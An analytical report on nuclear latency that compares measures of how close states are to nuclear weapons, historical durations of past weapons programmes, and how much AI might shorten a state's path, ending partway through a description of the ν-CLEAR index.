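# Nuclear latency and how far AI could shorten a state's path to nuclear weapons

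## What nuclear latency is and what its clock measures

Nuclear latency is the condition of a state that has the means to build nuclear weapons but has not built them. Japan is the usual example. It has a large nuclear power industry and has had the technology to separate plutonium since the 1970s, but it has no nuclear weapons. Analysts often express latency as the months or years a state would need to build a weapon if its leaders decided to. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and many more have come within reach of them. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024), a talk on Fuhrmann's book of the same name, counts 33 countries that have built plants of the kind that can make bomb material, some of them no bigger than a laboratory.

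Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that large language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a weapons programme has always needed. If they are right, a latent state could acquire nuclear weapons sooner. How much sooner depends on when the clock starts and what counts as acquiring them, and writers on latency have never agreed on either.

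The term grew out of conversations at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1964 and 1965. In his Princeton doctoral dissertation, *Latent Proliferation*, Feiveson (1972) recalled that he and two colleagues at the agency, Leonard Rodberg and Mason Willrich, first spoke of "incipient proliferation". He later came to think "latent" was slightly more descriptive. The concern is older than the term, since a US government report concluded in 1946 that inspections would not be enough if every nation ran its own atomic energy programme as it liked.

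Feiveson measured latency in two ways, by the size of the weapons programme a state could reasonably mount and by how quickly it could mount one. He called the second measure "intensity of latency". Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, kept only speed, defining latency as how quickly a state could develop a weapon from its present level of technology. He distinguished this from self-sufficiency, the ability to develop a weapon eventually without outside help, which no nuclear-armed state has ever shown.

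Definitions still differ. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) use "latency" only for capability that accumulates without any plan for a weapon, and use other terms for states that build the option on purpose. A broader definition that covers both is better suited to a question about time, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a state is building the option on purpose.

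### Material, device, delivery

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Neither can be mined, so a state has to make it. An enrichment plant makes highly enriched uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a weapon, in natural uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel.

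Enrichment and reprocessing plants both have civilian uses, so a power programme can take a state a long way toward producing fissile material before anyone has proposed a bomb. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, define latency solely as having a working enrichment or reprocessing capability. Pilat (2014), in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, uses a broader definition that also covers expertise, including tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words.

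Weaponization is the work of turning fissile material into a working explosive device. Delivery comes next, since a device becomes a weapon in the military sense only when an aircraft or missile can carry it to a target. Armed forces then need command arrangements, training and security before they can rely on the weapon. Fuhrmann reports wide agreement that getting fissile material is far harder than weaponization or delivery.

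The international rules also focus on nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and any member may leave on three months' notice. The treaty also promises its members access to civilian nuclear technology, and Kaplow found in *Latency* (2022) that membership therefore increases their latent capability.

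Safeguards under the treaty are meant to achieve "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", in the agency's words, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. After the world learned in 1991 that Iraq had run a large secret programme that inspectors had mostly missed, the agency gained broader inspection rights in states that consent to them. Its nonproliferation remit still covers only fissile material and related activities. Levite and Dalton point out that no international body has a formal mandate to assess weaponization or delivery.

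### Four clocks

"How far is this state from the bomb?" has at least four answers.

| Clock | Starts | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | When the state begins a dash for material | Enough fissile material for one weapon |
| Weaponization time | Enough fissile material in hand | One working explosive device |
| Time to a deliverable weapon | The decision to build, or material in hand | A weapon that an aircraft or missile can carry |
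| Time to a usable arsenal | The decision to build, or material in hand | Several weapons, with forces able to protect and use them |

Breakout time is named for breaking out of treaty commitments. Officials and journalists quote it more than the others because, as Levite and Dalton explain, material production is comparatively easy to observe and quantify. A specialist can calculate breakout time from a state's stock of uranium and the capacity of its plants. But the calculation covers only the time needed to produce material for a bomb, not the time needed to build one. When American officials said in 2023 that Iran could be under two weeks away, they were referring to the material.

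A hypothetical example shows how much the clocks can differ. Suppose a state has a stock of partly enriched uranium and has done little weapons work. It needs three weeks to finish the material, then twelve months to make a device, another six months to fit the device to a missile, and two more years to build a small arsenal. If one official says the state is three weeks from the bomb and another says it is more than a year away, both are correct, because the first is counting to the finished material and the second to the first device. Doubling the speed of the state's enrichment plant would shorten the path to a first device by only about ten days out of more than a year.

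A state can also be nearly ready to build a weapon before it has the material. In 1972, Feiveson thought it possible that Israel, and perhaps India, could build a weapon within weeks if it obtained the material. He expected India to have none until the late 1970s at the earliest, unless it broke a promise to Canada about the plutonium from one research reactor. India used that plutonium in the device it exploded in 1974. According to Levite and Dalton, it then probably waited until the 1980s or early 1990s to start producing a stockpile of weapons components, so many years separated the device from the arsenal, largely by choice.

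Weaponization time is counted from when the state has the material in hand, so any work it finished earlier shortens it. Two states with equal talent and equal stocks could face very different waits if one began its weapons research years before the other. Levite and Dalton contrast a state that is rich in material but behind on everything else with a state that is short of material but could have a deliverable warhead soon after the material arrived.

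Levite and Dalton also offer a rough scale. Latency, in their narrow sense, means being more than two years from a weapon, and deliberate hedging means being more than six months away. A "threshold" state is three to six months from a first device, and a state that keeps finished parts in separate places is hours or days away. They use these figures to separate categories and did not derive them by timing programmes. The threshold figure is for an explosive device, and they say a deliverable warhead would likely take longer. *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a thesis from Texas A&M University, measures the time to a deliverable weapon and adjusts for the state's motivation. Two estimates of "latency" may therefore differ by a year even if they rest on the same facts.

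### Where the clock starts

The time a state needs depends as much on where it starts as on what counts as the finish. Sagan reports estimates from *Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 study by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues. The study estimated that nine states with full access to fissile material, including Japan and West Germany, would need one year to build a first bomb. Fifteen states that had a reactor, but no fissile material outside their reactors and spent fuel, would need four years, and all other states would need six or more. Wohlstetter's team called these figures rough approximations based on American experience. Sagan objects that they assume American levels of competence and urgency, and a government united behind the project. He doubts that any general measure can work and calls a single measure of latency "a chimera", since two states at the same technical level may take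 quite different times.

The measured time also depends on which event starts the clock, and some governments never quite made a political decision that could serve as the start. Feiveson writes that France "drifted to the bomb". French scientists, officials and officers disagreed about whether to build a weapon, and the country had an advanced capability before any clear government decision. Starting the French clock at the first spending on nuclear research counts years in which the state was not trying to build a bomb, but starting it at the decision leaves out the years that made the bomb possible. The American and Soviet cases are easier because the decision came before the capability.

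Obtaining fissile material is a clearer starting point for the clock because it is a physical event, though outsiders may not learn the date. Starting there also gives a shorter time, and a reader who mistakes it for the length of a whole programme will greatly overestimate how fast a state without the material could build a weapon.

None of the clocks measures intent. A state with a weaponization time of six months may never start building a weapon, and Japan so far has not. Levite and Dalton put Japan within months of a weapon and find little public evidence of active plans for one. They also count some thirty states that explored nuclear weapons, or at least the option, between the 1950s and the 1980s; most stopped before building a weapon or reversed course. Capability has political effects of its own, and Fuhrmann's statistics suggest that these depend on intent. In the years after a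 state gained enrichment or reprocessing, its foreign policy and its rival's moved closer together if the state was not racing for a bomb, and further apart if it was.

States that do want the option also choose how fast to go. Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) sets out four approaches. A hedger builds up capability while putting off the decision to make weapons. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an article on his later book, gives Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina and Brazil as examples. A sprinter works openly and as fast as it can. A hider works in secret, which Levite and Dalton presume would lengthen the job, though they think it extremely hard to say by how much. A state in sheltered pursuit relies on a powerful patron's tolerance, as Israel did in the 1960s. States may also switch strategies, and Allison and Herzog describe hiders that start to sprint when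 they fear exposure. These differences make historical durations hard to interpret, because only a sprinter's elapsed time comes close to the shortest time the state could have managed, while a hedger may take twenty years because it doesn't want a bomb very much.

### Uplift as a difference between two timelines

AI uplift, in general, is what an actor can do with AI beyond what the same actor could do without it. For a state on the way to a weapon it comes down to a subtraction:

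uplift = T without AI − T with AI

Both times are for the same state and have the same start and end points. If a state would need eighteen months to get from material to device on its own, and fifteen with AI, the uplift is three months.

The first term, the time a state would need without AI, is easy to get wrong because that state still has its engineers, libraries, ordinary scientific software and perhaps foreign advisers. If a model answers a question that the state's own physicists could have settled in an afternoon, it has saved only an afternoon. The comparison also needs to use the same clock throughout. Cutting three months from weaponization brings the first device no closer while the state is still waiting two years for material, unless AI speeds up the material as well. Nobody can observe both terms, because a given state runs its programme either with AI or without it. An estimate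 of uplift therefore relies on programmes that ran before such models existed, and is subject to all the uncertainty in their dates. If the time without AI could be anywhere from one year to three, a claimed saving of two months is much smaller than the uncertainty.

The subtraction works better for states than for terrorist groups. A state with an industrial base, a budget and years to work can usually build a bomb eventually, so AI's effect can be measured as time saved. A terrorist group has no enrichment plant or reactor and would have to steal or buy its material. It might never succeed without AI, which would leave no duration to subtract from. The question for a group is whether AI could enable it to get a bomb at all. Evidence about groups therefore applies poorly to states, and vice versa. The durations and estimates that follow concern states.

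People who ask about AI and state nuclear programmes usually assume that the state already has its fissile material, because making it takes large plants and specialised equipment. Much of the wait is for these to be built and to run, and advice can speed that up only so much. Once the state has the material, a larger share of the remaining work depends on expertise, so a good adviser, human or machine, can save more time. Allison and Herzog see a less sharp distinction between the two stages, since they expect AI to help with producing material too.

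Forgetting this assumption can lead people to misjudge how close states are to a weapon, as an earlier episode shows. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told its member states that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to make nuclear weapons. He qualified what followed from this with the condition "if they have the required fissile material". According to Sagan, Greenpeace cited ElBaradei a year later for the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. That claim left out the condition, although most of those countries had not obtained the fissile material.

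## How long past nuclear weapons programmes took

Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the nine that have them now and South Africa, which made six and later dismantled them. The United States was the fastest, taking three and a half years from presidential approval to a test, and North Korea was the slowest, taking at least 24 years. These programmes are the best evidence of how long the work takes without AI, but for most of them, published sources give different years for when the programme began, when it succeeded, or both.

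### The ten successes

In the table below, a programme starts in the year a state's leaders committed to building a nuclear explosive, as far as outsiders can tell. "Inferred" marks a date that analysts worked out from other events, such as a plant opening or the test itself. "Disputed" marks a date that published accounts disagree about. The figures in the last two columns are differences between calendar years, so each could be off by almost a year.

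| State | Start of programme | Enough fissile material for one device | First device or test | Years from start to device | Years from material to device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | July 1945, test | 3 | under 1 |
| Soviet Union | 1943 or 1945, disputed | 1949, inferred | August 1949, test | 4–6 | under 1 |
| Britain | 1941 or 1946, disputed | 1952, inferred | October 1952, test | 6–11 | under 1 |
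| France | 1954 | 1958–59, inferred | February 1960, test | 5–6 | 1–2 |
| China | 1955 or 1956, disputed | 1964 | October 1964, test | 8–9 | under 1 |
| Israel | 1955 or 1958, inferred | about 1966, inferred | 1966–67, disputed; no confirmed test | 8–12 | about 1 or less |
| India | 1964 | 1964 at the earliest, inferred | May 1974, test | 10 | up to 10, with a pause |
| South Africa | 1971 or 1974, disputed | 1978–79, inferred | 1979; no confirmed test | 5–8 | about 1 or less |
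| Pakistan | 1972 | mid-1980s, inferred | 1987, disputed; test in May 1998 | 15 | roughly 1–3 |
| North Korea | 1980 or 1982, inferred | early 1990s, disputed | test in October 2006 or May 2009, disputed | 24–29 | 13–19, with a pause |

Most of the start dates come from two lists, one in Jo and Gartzke's *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (2006), which accompanies their 2007 article, and the other in political scientist Jacques Hymans's 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. The test dates come from *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes* by Laderman, Gough and colleagues (2026).

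Some of the start dates are uncertain. France's is firm, because Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France took the decision on 26 December 1954. For states that never announced a programme, Jo and Gartzke use the year in which suspicious activity visibly increased. They date North Korea's programme from 1982 because South Korean intelligence first reported construction at the Yongbyon nuclear site that year. The leadership must have decided earlier, but nobody outside the country knows how much earlier.

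The dates for fissile material are less reliable still. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010*, only the United States and Britain had declared their military stocks, and analysts had to estimate how much the others had made. Even Britain found many early records missing when it audited its production of highly enriched uranium. China is one of the clearer cases. Laderman and colleagues date its first production of highly enriched uranium to 1964, and it tested a device that October.

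### A device, a weapon or a test

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, ten years after Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri authorised a project to build one. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and did not turn the device into a weapon. Jo and Gartzke therefore date India's possession of nuclear weapons to 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. By that definition, the programme took 24 years.

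India's ten years also included a pause. Indira Gandhi, Shastri's successor, cancelled the project in 1966 and authorised another in 1972, so the government officially backed the work for less than four of the ten years. A group of scientists carried on without permission between 1967 and 1971, which makes the pause hard to measure. According to the *Nuclear Testing Chronology*, India announced in 1966 that it could produce nuclear weapons within 18 months. Its first test came eight years later. The claim may well have been too optimistic, but the delay doesn't show by how much, because the government didn't officially back the work for most of that time.

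The completion of Israel's programme is hard to date because Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and no one has established that it ever tested one. Its reactor at Dimona started up in December 1963, and plutonium production reportedly began in 1966. Jo and Gartzke count Israel as a nuclear state from 1966, when they say it had all the components ready to assemble. The historian Avner Cohen, relying on interviews with people from the programme, dates the first device to 1967 and deployment to 1969. Hymans's chart gives the Israeli project 15 years from 1958, which implies that it finished in 1973.

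In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash off South Africa, the kind of signal a nuclear explosion gives. Laderman and colleagues leave open whether it was an Israeli test, someone else's, or no nuclear explosion at all. Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025) write without qualification in *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* that South Africa helped Israel to conduct an atmospheric test in the South Atlantic. If success required a test, Israel would have succeeded in 1979 or not at all, depending on whether the flash was an Israeli test.

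South Africa has no confirmed test either, but its completion date is fairly certain because the government gave up its weapons, admitted to having had them and let inspectors examine what was left. The start date is less certain. In 1971 the government approved research on explosives for peaceful uses such as excavation, and IAEA safeguards officials estimate that the purpose became military around 1974. The programme took five years counting from 1974, which makes it the quickest since the 1940s, or eight years counting from 1971, about as long as China's.

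Hymans takes a successful test as the finish, or the entry of working weapons into service where a state skipped the test. He discusses that choice at length in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* (2010). Jo and Gartzke look for components ready to assemble. The resulting durations, in years, match for only two of the ten states:

| State | Hymans | Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|
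| United States | 3 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 4 | 6 |
| Britain | 6 | 11 |
| France | 6 | 6 |
| China | 9 | 8 |
| Israel | 15 | 11 |
| India | 10 | 24 |
| South Africa | 5 | 8 |
| Pakistan | 18 | 15 |
| North Korea | 29 | 24, counting to the 2006 test |

Jo and Gartzke's codebook appeared a month before North Korea's first test, so the last figure runs from their start date to that test. Hymans regards the test as a failure and counts to 2009 instead. The agreed figure of six years for France comes from subtracting one calendar year from another. The actual time from decision to explosion was five years and seven weeks.

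Scholars also disagree about which states belong on the list. Hymans based his on a 2004 article by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, which separates states that only explored nuclear weapons from those that pursued them. He removed Argentina because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project, moved Yugoslavia from exploring to pursuing, and added Syria, whose suspected project came to light only in 2007. Jo and Gartzke leave out Libya and Syria but include Argentina, Romania, Sweden, Taiwan and the wartime efforts of Germany and Japan.

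A state's apparent chance of success therefore depends on how serious an effort must be to count as an attempt. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, which aimed to bring some consensus to these lists, Bleek (2017) found that 31 states had at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 had launched programmes and ten had acquired deliverable weapons. Another published summary of the paper gives 16 programmes. Roughly 60 percent of the states that launched a programme acquired weapons, compared with about a third of those that at least explored them.

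### Later programmes took longer

Successful nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 have taken longer on average than earlier ones, although most experts have expected the time to shrink as knowledge and technology spread. *Botching the Bomb* (2012), an essay Hymans drew from his book, reported that seven states launched dedicated projects before 1970 and all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten states launched projects from 1970 on. Three succeeded, after an average of about 17 years, six gave up, and Iran's outcome was still open. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who had both worked in the American nuclear weapons establishment, were among those who expected faster projects. They wrote in a book published in 2009 that any well-industrialised society with enough money and determination could have a bomb in under three years.

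The durations in Hymans's chart roughly match the averages, with a mean of 7.6 years for the seven early projects and 17.3 for the three later ones. The early mean is slightly above seven because of Israel, and it falls to 6.7 years if Israel's first weapon is dated to 1967 instead of 1973.

The averages depend more on whose dates are used and which states are counted. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, the early successes took almost ten years on average, mostly because India took 24, and the later ones took about 16. This shrinks the gap between the two periods from ten years to six. The later average also covers only three states, and North Korea accounts for more than half of their combined years. Without North Korea, the average in Hymans's chart is eleven and a half years, based on South Africa and Pakistan.

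The perfect early success rate depends more on which programmes are counted than the averages do. Jo and Gartzke count five more programmes that began before 1970 and produced no weapons, those of Germany, Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia and Taiwan. On their list, seven of the twelve programmes begun before 1970 succeeded (58 percent), as did three of the nine begun afterwards (33 percent), if North Korea's later test is included. Hymans considers Germany, Sweden and Taiwan to have only dabbled. He also says that the other available lists show the same basic trend. This one does, but the fall is smaller than the drop from 100 percent to 30.

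### The programmes that never finished

The first table includes only states that succeeded, so its durations are a poor guide to what a state can expect when it starts. It leaves out Libya, which tried for 33 years according to Hymans's chart, as well as Yugoslavia (13 years), Brazil (12), Iraq (9), South Korea (8) and Syria (6). It also leaves out Iran, which had been trying for 26 years when he made the chart. No one knows how long these projects would have taken to succeed, but none produced a weapon in the time it had.

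Statisticians call this censoring, which means that observation stops before the event of interest has happened, as when a patient leaves a medical trial alive. Excluding such patients would make the disease look deadlier than it is, because only the deaths would remain. Excluding unfinished weapons programmes similarly makes bombs look quicker to build than they are, because only the programmes that produced a bomb remain.

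A simple correction is to count all the years that states spent trying, including those that produced no weapon. The ten later projects in Hymans's chart total 159 years: 52 for the three that succeeded, 81 for the six that gave up and 26 for Iran. That is one success for every 53 years of effort. The early projects had one success for every 7.6 years, which is also their average time to success because none of them failed. By this measure, later programmes took about seven times as many years of effort per success, whereas averaging only the successful projects gives a ratio of little more than two.

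The correction wrongly assumes that a programme is equally likely to succeed in every year, when it has almost no chance in its first. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method for censored data, avoids this assumption. It takes the successes in order of how long they took and calculates, at each one, the share of programmes still running that succeeded at that point.

1. Ten later programmes were running when South Africa succeeded in its fifth year, so 90 percent remained without a bomb.
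2. Five of the others had stopped before Pakistan succeeded in its eighteenth year. Pakistan was one of four still running, and three quarters of 90 percent leaves 67.5 percent.
3. Only North Korea and Libya had run as long as 29 years when North Korea succeeded. Half of 67.5 percent leaves about 34 percent.

The estimated share of later programmes without a bomb does not fall below half until year 29, so their median time to a bomb is 29 years, compared with six for the earlier programmes. The 29-year figure is too uncertain to quote as a forecast, because the last step in the estimate depends on two countries. But the 17-year average understates how long the later programmes needed, since a typical one had not succeeded after 17 years and most had stopped trying.

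Even this method assumes that a state that gave up would otherwise have done as well as those that carried on. The estimate is therefore still too generous for programmes that stopped because they were going badly. Others stopped for reasons that had little to do with progress, so their endings are little evidence of how hard the engineering was. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 after receiving American guarantees of protection, and Brazil ended its project in 1990 as part of a settlement with Argentina. Israel bombed Syria's reactor before it was finished.

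Deliberate pauses distort the figures in the opposite direction, because they lengthen a programme for reasons other than technical difficulty. India's pause is the clearest example. North Korea also froze its plutonium production for about eight years under a 1994 agreement.

### Why they slowed down

Hymans blames politicians for slow weapons programmes. Building a bomb takes large numbers of scientists and engineers who work carefully, cooperate and report problems honestly to their superiors. He argues that they do this when they control their own work, and stop when leaders bully them, set impossible deadlines or promote loyal people over competent ones. In states with strong, professional civil services, leaders stand to lose by interfering in these ways and mostly refrain. Where power is personal and officials depend on the ruler's favour, nothing restrains the ruler, and the leaders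 most eager for a bomb interfere the most.

Most of the states trying to build a bomb before 1970 were of the first kind, and most since then have been of the second. On this view, the later governments were worse at running the work, which had not itself become harder.

Hymans's best case is China, which seems to contradict him. In the 1950s and 1960s it was poor, isolated and ruled by Mao Zedong, yet it tested a bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of its own target. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, put expertise ahead of political reliability and shielded the scientists from Mao's campaigns. Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent leading scientists to work on farms and wrecked the nuclear submarine project of the same period. If the bomb project had only kept to its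 schedule, it would still have been under way and would probably have been wrecked too.

By contrast, Yugoslavia's weapons project, which its leader Josip Broz Tito ordered in 1974, ended in 1987 without producing a weapon. Many of the country's scientists had trained in leading Western laboratories, but thousands of scientists and engineers emigrated, including several of those Tito had first relied on. Others stayed and worked against the military programme, and one physicist became a prominent anti-nuclear campaigner.

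Hymans thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the inspections and export controls that grew up around it, came too late to explain the slowdown, which began in the 1970s. He accepts that they help today, but points out that until the early 1990s inspections and export controls were too weak even to expose Iraq's programme.

Hymans's argument is stronger against the formal rules than against suppliers' refusals. After India's 1974 test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan when Pakistan would not accept full safeguards. France later withdrew from a planned plutonium separation plant there, and according to Grape and colleagues, Pakistan finished it alone only in the early 2000s. By then Pakistan had long relied on uranium instead, with the help of stolen centrifuge designs. These refusals delayed Pakistan in the same decade when Hymans thinks the regime was too weak to matter.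 Grape and colleagues also find that the effect of export controls varied greatly between states. South Africa could buy or make most of what it needed even under sanctions, because its programme was so primitive.

Another possible explanation is a weaker industrial base. Hymans tests this using income per head, and finds that the states that failed were richer at the outset than those that succeeded, averaging $5,520 against $3,773 in 1990 international dollars. This suggests that later programmes were not short of money, but it is much weaker evidence about industry, because Libya and Iraq were rich from oil, and oil revenue does not supply a country with toolmakers or chemical plants. Most of the later states also had nuclear experience, having run a research reactor for years before they decided to seek a bomb, whereas the first three programmes started from almost nothing.

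Secrecy may have done more harm than Hymans allows. The early programmes were secret too, but they broke no treaty and had no inspectors to avoid. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that wants a bomb has to hide whatever it cannot pass off as civilian. None of the three states that later succeeded was in the treaty at the time. South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. Of the six states that gave up, all but Brazil were members when they did so. This pattern could mean that the treaty obstructed these programmes or that the most determined states stayed out of it.

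Some of these states may also have been in no hurry. Hymans answers that his list includes only states that had decided to build a bomb, and that a programme can move quickly without strong support from leaders. Several French prime ministers tried to bury the 1954 decision, but France still tested a bomb little more than five years later. He thinks leaders usually lose interest because the programme is already in trouble. That is plausible for Libya, which had bought most of what it needed but left much of it in packing crates. It fits South Korea less well, since American pressure and promises explain its retreat without any technical failure.

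Management probably did matter, since the Chinese case is hard to explain without it and money alone clearly was not enough. But the evidence is too weak to show that management is the main reason for the slowdown. Around 1970, the states seeking a bomb, the legal limits, what suppliers would sell and what the superpowers would tolerate all changed at almost the same time, and seventeen cases are too few to separate these causes. Hymans concedes that the quality of a state's institutions is difficult to measure precisely, and anyone who judges a programme's management after it has failed will tend to find fault with it.

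The industrial democracies with the strongest scientific institutions had either built the bomb by 1970 or decided against it, so the later record contains almost no states like Germany or Japan. The slowdown therefore does not show that a capable state would now need 17 years, and Hymans's own theory implies that such a state would be quick.

### Base rates

A state with a solid industrial base, steady political backing and scientists who are left to do their work has usually taken three to ten years to get from decision to first device, with about six in the middle. States without these advantages have failed more often than they have succeeded, and those that succeeded generally took 15 years or more. South Africa, which took five to eight years, is the only clear exception since 1970.

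Building a device took far less time than getting the material for it. Seven of the ten states had a device within about two years of having enough material, and most of the seven had one within a year. Pakistan probably took between one and three years. India and North Korea took much longer, but both paused for political reasons, and North Korea's first test largely failed. American intelligence agencies had assumed since the 1990s that North Korea already had one or two weapons, partly because they thought the last step was easy.

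A year or less is therefore the normal interval, but it comes from states that had been preparing to use the material while they waited for it. The United States, for instance, was designing bombs at Los Alamos while its plants were still producing the uranium and plutonium for them. The interval was short because much of the work overlapped, so it does not measure how much work there was in total.

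A state that already has its fissile material and only then starts on a weapon would have no such head start. Of the 17 states on his list, Hymans finds that only India had separated fissile material readily available when it launched its project. India took ten years in all. It took two years from the second authorisation in 1972, but by then its scientists had worked on the device for several years without permission.

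## Indices that rank states by nuclear capacity

Researchers judge a state's nuclear latency from what its industry produces, which reactors it has run and whether it has plants that can make fissile material, and they combine this evidence into a list or a score. They cannot estimate latency by timing weapons programmes, because most states that could build a nuclear weapon have never finished one, and many never tried. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) found that earlier counts of latent nuclear states ranged from five to as many as 69.

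### Counting industries

In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Meyer listed what a low-technology weapons programme would need and checked which countries had it. His ten indicators covered uranium, heavy industry, electricity and several kinds of specialist. Because national statistics do not show how many competent nuclear engineers a country has, Meyer assumed that a country had them if it had run a research reactor for three years. He inferred that a country had electronics and explosives specialists if it manufactured cars, or if it assembled cars and manufactured radios and televisions. By these indicators, 34 states had the latent capability to build nuclear weapons in 1982.

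Richard Stoll later extended Meyer's data and counted 48 such states in 1992. Much of the increase came from Stoll's assumption that any country could buy uranium, so a lack of deposits no longer ruled a country out. Hymans used Stoll's figures in a 2006 book to argue that far more states could build the bomb than had done so, and that controls on the supply of nuclear technology were losing their value.

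Jo and Gartzke turned Meyer's list of indicators into a score for 192 countries, covering the years up to 2002. They dropped some indicators, such as cement production, because almost any country could meet them. A country gets one point for each of the seven remaining components it has, so scores range from zero to seven.

| Component | Evidence that earns the point | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
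| Nuclear material | Uranium deposits, or uranium already produced | Material |
| Metallurgists | Steel or aluminium production | Expertise |
| Chemical engineers | Nitric or sulphuric acid production | Expertise |
| Nitric acid capacity | Fertiliser production | Industry |
| Nuclear engineers | Three years of running a reactor | Expertise |
| Electronics and explosives specialists | Vehicle and radio or television production | Expertise |
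| Electricity | At least 200 megawatts of capacity, or an equivalent output | Industry |

Jo and Gartzke recorded only whether a country had each component, because they saw no clear way to decide how much of it would be enough. They published two versions of the score. When an industry closes, the country loses its point in one version but keeps it in the other, on the assumption that the skills survive.

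Their scores correlate at 0.987 with Meyer's, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is weak evidence that either set of scores is accurate, since both rely on nearly the same substitutes. Known cases are a better test, and Sagan found several that fit badly. By their index, North Korea lacked three of the seven components in 2001, although it had already separated plutonium and would test a device five years later. South Africa lacked two, although it had built six weapons and still had hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Trinidad and Tobago, which had never run a research reactor, scored higher than North Korea.

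One problem is that some indicators are poor substitutes for the capacities they are meant to measure. North Korea got no point for electronics and explosives specialists because it lacked the required consumer industries, yet it was a major exporter of long-range missiles. Another problem is that adding the points lets a strength in one area make up for a gap in another. A country loses one point for having no nuclear material, the same as for having no television factory.

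### Counting plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach avoided most of these substitutes by looking for actual enrichment and reprocessing plants. They searched public sources on each of the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was very unlikely to have built anything more advanced. They added a plant to their Nuclear Latency dataset only if they found at least two independent sources for it, and they ruled a country out only after finding at least five sources indicating that it had never pursued such a plant.

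The dataset covers 241 plants built between 1939 and 2012. For each plant, it lists the dates of construction and operation, size, technology, any military purpose, secrecy, safeguards and foreign help. It does not combine these details into a score. In the original analysis, any state with at least one working plant counts as latent, but other researchers can use a stricter definition, for example by leaving out laboratories. A later release, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, has 253 plants.

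By the lenient rule, 31 countries have had the capacity to build nuclear weapons, and ten of them went on to do so. The list includes every state that has built a bomb because all ten made fissile material. It also includes Romania and Algeria, which had one plant each, and Yugoslavia, which could separate plutonium only in laboratory quantities.

The choice of measure also affects whether latency seems to be spreading. Stoll's count kept rising into the 1990s, but Fuhrmann and Tkach found that the number of countries with working plants had been fairly steady since the early 1970s. The number of working plants peaked in 1987, when 22 countries ran a total of 99. Sagan argued that counts like Stoll's exaggerated how many states were close to a weapon, which made the Non-Proliferation Treaty look like a failure.

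### Japan under two measures

Japan scores seven out of seven under Jo and Gartzke's rules. It makes steel, acids, fertiliser, cars and televisions, generates far more electricity than the threshold and has run reactors for decades. It also has uranium in the ground and in reactor fuel. Fuhrmann and Tkach also place it near the top, among the few countries without nuclear weapons that have commercial-scale plants. The two measures give similar results for Japan but different ones for the countries it is compared with. The scores below are for 2001 and follow from Jo and Gartzke's rules and the gaps that Sagan reports.

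| State | Additive score | Plants that can make fissile material |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 7 | Enrichment and reprocessing, on a commercial scale |
| Peru | 7 | None |
| South Africa | 5 | Enrichment plants, by then closed |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 5 | None |
| North Korea | 4 | Reprocessing, below commercial scale |

Peru, Colombia, Thailand and Venezuela all match Japan on the additive index. Each had a research reactor and ordinary industries, which was enough for the maximum score, so Japan's decades of investment in enrichment and reprocessing could not raise its score above theirs. On a facility-based measure, that investment separates Japan from Peru.

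The facility-based result is much more useful for judging how soon a state could have a bomb. Peru, unlike Japan, would first have to build a plant to make the material. But a count of working plants has its own flaw, because it leaves out material already produced. South Africa's enrichment plants had closed, but the uranium they had produced was still there. A good measure of latency would include stocks of material as well as the plants that make them.

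### Letting the data set the weights

In both approaches, the researchers decide in advance how much weight to give each piece of evidence. In *Introducing ν-CLEAR* (2020), Bradley Smith and William Spaniel instead estimate the weights from the data. They treat a state's nuclear proficiency as not directly observable and infer it from observable activities, such as reprocessing, running power plants and exploring nuclear weapons.

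Their method, item-response theory, is common in educational testing, where examiners estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. In a standard version, the chance that a state carries out activity *j* is:

Pr(activity *j*) = F(b_j × (θ − a_j))

Here θ is the state's proficiency, a_j is the difficulty of the activity, and b_j measures how sharply the activity separates proficient states from the rest. F converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

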